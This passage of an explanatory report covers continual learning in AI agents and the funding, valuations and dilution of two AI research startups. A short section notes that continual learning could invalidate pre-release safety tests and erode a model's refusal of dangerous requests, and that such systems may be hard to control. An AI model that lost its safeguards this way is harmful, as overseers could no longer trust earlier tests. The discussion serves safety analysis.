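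That prediction doesn't seem to have come true. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026, still finds that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". But this may not matter much if agents can get the same results another way. Patel spent about 17 minutes of a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Amodei on whether continual learning is necessary, and in February Amodei said he doubted that it was.

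The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes this view further and expects that larger systems with more context will eventually be indistinguishable from people who learn on the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that AI would transform society even without continual learning. Progress in 2026 supports Mowshowitz's claim, since models with frozen weights went from answering exam questions to working on open problems in physics.

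It supports Lambert less clearly, because those problems don't depend on knowing one workplace. Suppose an office worker reads and writes 20,000 words a day. A window of two million tokens holds about 1.5 million words, so an agent that took over the job could keep everything in context for 75 working days, or about 15 weeks. After that, it would have to choose what to write down. Amodei's scepticism is justified if good notes can preserve what an employee learns in five years. But if much of that is skill that nobody can put into words, Patel is right about that job, even if he is wrong about AI in general.

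*Learning on the Job* provides some support for each side. Notes alone let the agents solve 22 tasks they couldn't do before, so written notes can improve performance as well as recall. The other 62 tasks remained unsolved, although some may have been too hard for the model however it learned. Robots may need weight updates more than office agents do, because they encounter far more situations than anyone could describe in text.

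### Safety tests on a changing model

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, and those tests remain useful afterwards partly because the model's weights are frozen. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. Testing is harder still if a model learns separately for each customer, because each customer would soon have a different model.

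A developer could repeat the tests after each update and restore the old weights if the model failed. But the tests would have to cover much more than the new material. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, learning trivia made the model worse at mathematics. Later updates could also erase a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since that too comes from training. Notes stored outside the weights can also change behaviour, but a person can read a bad note and delete it.

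Liu expects systems with several parts learning at once to be "really hard to control", since it may be unclear which part caused a mistake. Amodei has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe. A rule against continual learning would prohibit the ability Core Automation emphasizes most.

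## How the two companies raised their money

Neither company has anything to sell yet, so investors pay for its researchers and computing. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion in two rounds. Core Automation sought up to $1 billion in January but has reportedly received only $100 million. In the table, "announced" figures come from the company itself, "filed" figures from an SEC filing, and "reported" figures only from the press or investment researchers.

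| Date (2026) | Company | Event | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Flapping Airplanes | Raised $180 million | $1.5 billion | Amount announced, valuation reported |
| January | Core Automation | Sought $500 million to $1 billion | Not given | Reported |
| By May | Core Automation | Raised $100 million | About $1 billion | Reported |
| May | Core Automation | In talks for $300 million to $500 million | About $4 billion | Reported |
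| July | Flapping Airplanes | In talks about a new round | $5 billion | Reported |
| August | Core Automation | Sought up to $500 million | Not given | Filed |
| October | Flapping Airplanes | Raised $1 billion | $6 billion | Amount announced, valuation reported |

### Who invested, and how firm the figures are

Both valuations of Flapping Airplanes come from press reports. EconoTimes attributes the $1.5 billion figure to TechCrunch and the $6 billion figure to Bloomberg, and neither GV nor Index Ventures gave a valuation in its January essay. Several outlets give the same numbers, but they mostly repeat one another, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the numbers are right.

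GV, Sequoia, Index Ventures and Menlo Ventures invested in Flapping Airplanes in January. A wiki entry also lists XTX Ventures, Conviction and a few smaller investors. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the October round, joined by Sequoia, GV, Kleiner Perkins and Nvidia. Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) adds Valor and Atreides Management, and reports that Mark Xu, a partner at Index Ventures, joined the board.

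Index Ventures had money to invest, having raised $2 billion in August to back more AI companies, according to Stanciuc. It also had a reason to like a high price, because it already owned shares that would gain value on paper. Lux Capital doesn't appear among the January investors, so it probably had no earlier stake that would gain in the same way. Its willingness to pay the October price is therefore better evidence than Index's that the price was reasonable.

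The figures for Core Automation are less well sourced. According to AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, the January target comes from internal materials that The Information saw, and the company began raising money only weeks after its incorporation. The best available source for the first $100 million is Sacra, which lists Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel as reported participants and found no public record of who led the round.

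Sacra also lists the company's most recent valuation as about $4 billion, but that was only a target in talks that were at an early stage in May. The last valuation at which anyone reportedly invested was about $1 billion. The maximum in the August filing matches the top of the range discussed in May, so the filing is probably for the same round.

Axios reported the maximum amount in that filing, but not a valuation or the amount sold. US companies that sell shares privately normally notify the SEC on Form D, which lists the total offered and the amount already sold separately. The form is due within 15 days of the first sale. If Core Automation used it, the company had probably sold some shares by August or was about to. Nobody appears to have reported since then that the round has closed.

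In January, Core Automation sought roughly three to six times what Flapping Airplanes had just raised, but by October, Flapping Airplanes had raised almost 12 times as much as Core Automation is known to have received. Even if Core Automation raised the full $500 million on top of its first $100 million, its total would be about half of Flapping Airplanes'.

The reason isn't public. Investors may not have been willing to pay the price that Core Automation's plan required. A company valued at $1 billion, including the new money, would have to sell all of itself to raise $1 billion, so at that price the first round had to be much smaller than planned. Flapping Airplanes also had working chip software to demonstrate by October, while Core Automation's plans depend on agents that its rivals can rent too. But startups often start negotiations with a high number, and Tworek may have decided to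 sell fewer shares until the company was worth more.

### What share the investors bought

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It can be stated before or after the new money comes in, and the difference matters for how much of the company the investors get:

share sold = new money / (valuation before the round + new money)

If Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation includes the new $1 billion, the company was worth $5 billion before the investment and the investors bought 16.7% of it. If the valuation excludes the new money, they bought 14.3%.

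| Round | Share sold if the valuation includes the new money | Share sold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes, January | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Flapping Airplanes, October | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Core Automation, first $100 million | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Core Automation, terms discussed in May | 7.5% to 12.5% | 7.0% to 11.1% |

Bipsiq, a small site, calls the $6 billion a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the new money. It cites no source, but startups usually quote the post-money figure because it's larger, so 16.7% is the better guess.

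The same distinction affects the claim that the company's value quadrupled in nine months. If both valuations include the money raised, part of the rise from $1.5 billion to $6 billion is the $1 billion raised in October. In that case, the January investors paid $180 million for 12% of the company, and the October round reduced their share to 10%, worth $600 million, or 3.3 times what they paid. If neither valuation includes the money raised, their shares are worth 3.6 times what they paid. New shares for employees would lower both multiples slightly.

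These are gains on paper. The January investors can't easily sell their shares, and a later round at a lower price could wipe out much of the gain.

### What the money buys

The founders of Flapping Airplanes said in January that most of their money goes on computing. Sacra expects Core Automation's main costs to be computing and researchers.

At the HRM-Text run's price per calculation, a test that can reveal a saving of 30% costs $70,000. A billion dollars would buy about 14,000 of these tests, and Core Automation's $100 million would buy about 1,400. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, which would cost around $1.5 billion at the same rate. OpenAI surely pays less per calculation, but a billion dollars is still closer to the cost of training one frontier model than several.

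Flapping Airplanes can therefore afford a long search using small and medium-sized models. If it finds a promising method, it will probably have to raise more money to show that the method works in full-size models.

The money also has to last, because Cahn expects some of the company's projects to take five to ten years. Spread over five years, the $1 billion October round comes to $200 million a year, slightly more than the whole January round. A company that spends $20 billion a year on computing would spend the entire October round in about 18 days.

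Salaries are a smaller cost for Flapping Airplanes. Rojas reports that the company has a couple of dozen staff, so the October round comes to about $40 million per employee. Even if each employee cost $1 million a year, the payroll would be about $24 million, or 12% of that yearly $200 million.

Established researchers like those Core Automation recruits can cost far more. A startup that wants to hire a senior researcher from OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have to compete with an offer of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay, according to the venture firm Leonis Capital's study of how investors value young AI research companies. A Chinese version of the study appears in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026).

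Startups usually answer such offers with shares, which is why the valuation matters. Suppose a researcher wants shares worth $30 million. That is 3% of a company valued at $1 billion, 0.75% at $4 billion, and 0.5% at $6 billion. With a high valuation, a company can hire more people before the founders run out of shares to give, and it can keep its cash for chips. Core Automation therefore has a reason to want a $4 billion valuation even if it doesn't need much more cash. The researcher takes a risk by accepting shares, because they will be worth less than $30 million if the valuation falls.

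Nvidia is the only investor reported to have invested in both companies. It has stakes in 34 of the 119 companies in the Leonis study, more than any venture firm. Sacra explains that Nvidia often backs startups that are likely to buy its hardware. When Flapping Airplanes or Core Automation rents computing power, some of the money goes back to Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia can profit overall even if its shares in the startup lose value, so its investment is weaker evidence of faith in the research than an ordinary fund's.

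### How investors price a company without a product

The press calls companies like these neolabs, meaning startups that raise large sums for AI research before they have a product. Leonis counted 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, an average of about $790 million each. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40, with $40 billion between them. There is no settled definition, and Leonis also includes companies working on humanoid robots and drug discovery. Compared with the Leonis average, Flapping Airplanes is well funded, while Core Automation has received about an eighth of that amount.

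Only 16 of the 119 have disclosed any revenue, and even among those, revenue doesn't explain valuations well. Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Skild, which builds AI for robots, were both valued at $14 billion. That was 35 times Mistral's yearly revenue of about $400 million and 467 times Skild's $30 million.

An investor can still work out what would have to be true for a price to make sense. Leonis compares labs by the return they would give if they were eventually worth $100 billion. Its figures fit a simple formula:

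return = final value × (1 − later dilution) / valuation today

Later dilution is the fraction of an investor's stake lost as the company sells more shares. In one of Leonis's examples, a lab valued at $32 billion needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it ends up worth $100 billion, today's investors make about 2.5 times their money, which implies dilution of 20%. Investors in a lab valued at $1 billion that needs only another $300 million would make about 87 times their money.

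If Flapping Airplanes grows from its $6 billion valuation to $100 billion, with the same 20% dilution, the October investors would get back 13 times their money. If the company otherwise becomes worthless, they need a 7.5% chance of success to break even on average, and a 22.5% chance to triple their money, which is closer to what investors want for such a risk. The October round also diluted the January investors' stake by a sixth, but they paid a much lower price, so the same outcome would return 44 times their money. They needed only a 2.3% chance of success to break even.

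The $100 billion and the 20% are assumptions, and changing either one raises or lowers all of these chances together. The comparison between the two dates depends on them much less. In October, investors were willing to pay as if success were more than three times as likely as in January, or would be worth more than three times as much.

Public evidence for so large a change is hard to find. The company roughly doubled its staff and demonstrated its chip software, but it has shown nothing publicly about data efficiency. Investors may have seen more in private.

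Leonis finds this pattern across the whole group. A neolab's price moves when a famous researcher joins, when the company secures a large supply of computing power, or when it shows investors selected results of its own tests. Biotech companies also spend years on research before they earn anything, but their prices move when a drug passes a clinical trial by standards regulators set, and neolabs have no such common test.

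The least reliable signal that Leonis describes is how fast a company's valuation has been rising. Enthusiastic investors push up the price, then treat the rise as a reason to pay more next time. GV comes close to this reasoning in its January essay when it argues that AI must have huge wins left because firms that had backed the established laboratories were also backing Flapping Airplanes.

Startups don't always raise money at the valuation they seek. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. In late 2025 it reportedly sought money at $50 billion, but the round didn't close, so Leonis treats $12 billion as the last real price. Core Automation's $4 billion should likewise be treated as an asking price until someone reports that investors have paid it.

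Leonis also sorts the labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how soon a successful one could make money. It names each type after the kind of funder that suits it.

| Type of lab | Cost of testing the idea | Time to revenue after success | Number of labs | Share of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Long | 60 | 60% |
| Strategic | High | Short | 24 | 30% |
| Venture | Lower | Short | 26 | 8% |
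| Grant | Lower | Long | 9 | 2% |

States are natural funders of the sovereign type because they can pay for a capability without expecting a profit, as the US government did with the Apollo programme. Companies such as Nvidia are natural funders of strategic labs because they gain in ways other than direct profit. Universities and charities traditionally fund the grant type.

Leonis puts AI that improves itself in the sovereign group, and Core Automation's plan for an automated laboratory and Flapping Airplanes' learning research both seem to belong there. Flapping Airplanes' chip software, however, could find customers within the roughly 24 months that Leonis allows a venture-type lab to start earning revenue. This may be another reason the company talked so much about chips in October, since most of its money comes from venture funds, which normally have to repay their own investors within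 about ten years.

### Rounds sold at two prices

A reported valuation can also hide that some investors paid much less than others. Louis Lehot, a lawyer who works on such deals, explains how in Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*. A lead investor might buy shares at a valuation of $200 million. Three to eight weeks later, other investors buy at $500 million, and the company announces the higher figure.

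The space data-center startup Starcloud announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. According to two sources in Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark alone led the first stage of the round, at a valuation of only $250 million. The second stage closed days later.

Newcomer doesn't give the size of each stage, so suppose the first was $50 million and the second $120 million, with both valuations including the new money. The first investors would then have bought 20% of the company. The second stage would have reduced their stake to 17.8%, worth $196 million, almost four times what they had paid days earlier. The second group would have got 10.9%. Together, the investors would have paid $170 million for 28.7% of the company, at an average valuation of about $590 million, a little over half of the announced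 figure.

Employees can lose out from this. Someone who is offered 0.1% of the company when they join may believe the shares are worth $1.1 million, when investors in the same round paid an average of about $590,000 for a stake that size.

Founders accept the lower first price because a prestigious investor's name helps them recruit staff and attract other investors. Lehot also thinks the second price can be fair if something important happened between the stages, such as a new product or a large contract. But the next round's investors will find the earlier terms when they examine the company, and the founders will have to explain the gap.

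Estimates of how common these deals are vary widely. Carta, which keeps share records for startups, counted 20 over six to twelve months, according to Lehot. Weston Moyer, an investor at MVP Ventures, told Newcomer that they made up about a quarter of the deals he had seen recently, and six other investors gave similar estimates. The share among all startups is probably much lower, because Moyer mainly sees popular startups where a famous firm can demand a discount, a group that includes neolabs.

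Funding announcements often don't show whether a round had stages. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, raised $1.1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion in a round led by Sequoia and Lightspeed, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gives only the final valuation. The investors own 21.6% of the company if they all bought at that valuation, and more if some bought earlier at a lower one.

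Flapping Airplanes may have raised its January money in stages, though the evidence is slight. GV wrote that it was co-leading the company's "initial funding rounds", in the plural, with Sequoia, and that Index Ventures and Menlo were participating. Index Ventures described itself at the time as a co-leader alongside GV and Sequoia. Both descriptions would be accurate if GV and Sequoia led a first round and Index Ventures joined them in leading a second. It is also possible that one of the firms was imprecise, as investors often are about who led a popular deal.

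Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training startup Mercor, wrote that in six months he had seen about half a dozen rounds in which Sequoia invested in two stages and everyone presented only the higher valuation. He called this "deceptive". Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that the practice was rare. Foody's post, as Newcomer quotes it, doesn't mention Flapping Airplanes.

None of this shows that anyone invested at a valuation below $1.5 billion in January. If somebody did, the investors together got more than 12% of the company for their $180 million. Nothing suggests that the October round had stages. Core Automation's reported valuation rose from $1 billion to $4 billion in separate talks. The jump looks a little like a two-stage deal, but nobody has reported that investors in one round paid different prices.

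### Whether the prices make sense

The best argument for paying billions before there is a product is that AI research can start earning money unusually fast. Leonis points out that venture firms avoided hard technology in the 2010s because finding out whether an idea worked took hundreds of millions of dollars and many years, and building factories and satisfying regulators took years more. A better language model needs no factory, and customers can use it over the internet as soon as it is ready, so a breakthrough can bring in paying customers within months. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research organizations and became very large businesses.

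This fits Flapping Airplanes fairly well. If it found an algorithm that could learn a company's work from 500 records, it could probably sell the result within a year. But being able to sell software quickly would not help it find the algorithm sooner.

A breakthrough could also benefit the world without making money for the shareholders. Leonis gives the example of railways, which changed the economy and repeatedly ruined their investors. Rivals could copy a learning algorithm, so the investors also need the company to keep it secret, or stay ahead, long enough to earn many billions of dollars from it.

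The main criticism of neolab valuations is that they depend on the founders' reputations. Leonis compares the market to an auction for researchers who leave large laboratories. It estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead the training of a model near the frontier. After Jeff Dean left Google, his new company, Discovery Loop, planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion.

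Index Ventures more or less confirms this in its account of meeting the Spectors, which opens with the claim that with some founders "it doesn't matter what they're building". Xu had known Asher Spector since they were students at Harvard. When Asher mentioned on a walk that the brothers were thinking of starting something, Xu texted a colleague that he could physically feel his excitement. The essay is mostly about the people, with a paragraph on data efficiency.

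Betting on people can make sense when there is little else to judge. They are a research company's scarcest resource, and they keep some value if it fails. Leonis cites Inflection, Adept and Character, AI startups whose teams still attracted larger companies when the businesses couldn't continue on their own. This limits investors' losses, but probably not by much for someone who invested at a $6 billion valuation. To match that valuation, a buyer would have to pay about $250 million for each of the company's two dozen employees.

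If investors paid only for track records in training large models, Core Automation should have raised more than Flapping Airplanes, because Tworek and Anil have such records and the founders of Flapping Airplanes had none when they started. Investors who backed the Spectors were paying for things that are harder to measure, including the brothers' gift for finding talented people and the enthusiasm of other investors.

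Leonis expects venture funds to move towards labs that can earn revenue soon, and governments or large companies to pay for the slow and expensive ones. It doesn't expect the whole group to collapse. The shift in funding would favour the chip software at Flapping Airplanes over its learning research, and it would make Core Automation's next round harder unless the "company brain" becomes a product. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Private investors usually become more careful when public prices fall, so if Core Automation was still selling shares by then, it may have had to settle for less than $4 billion.
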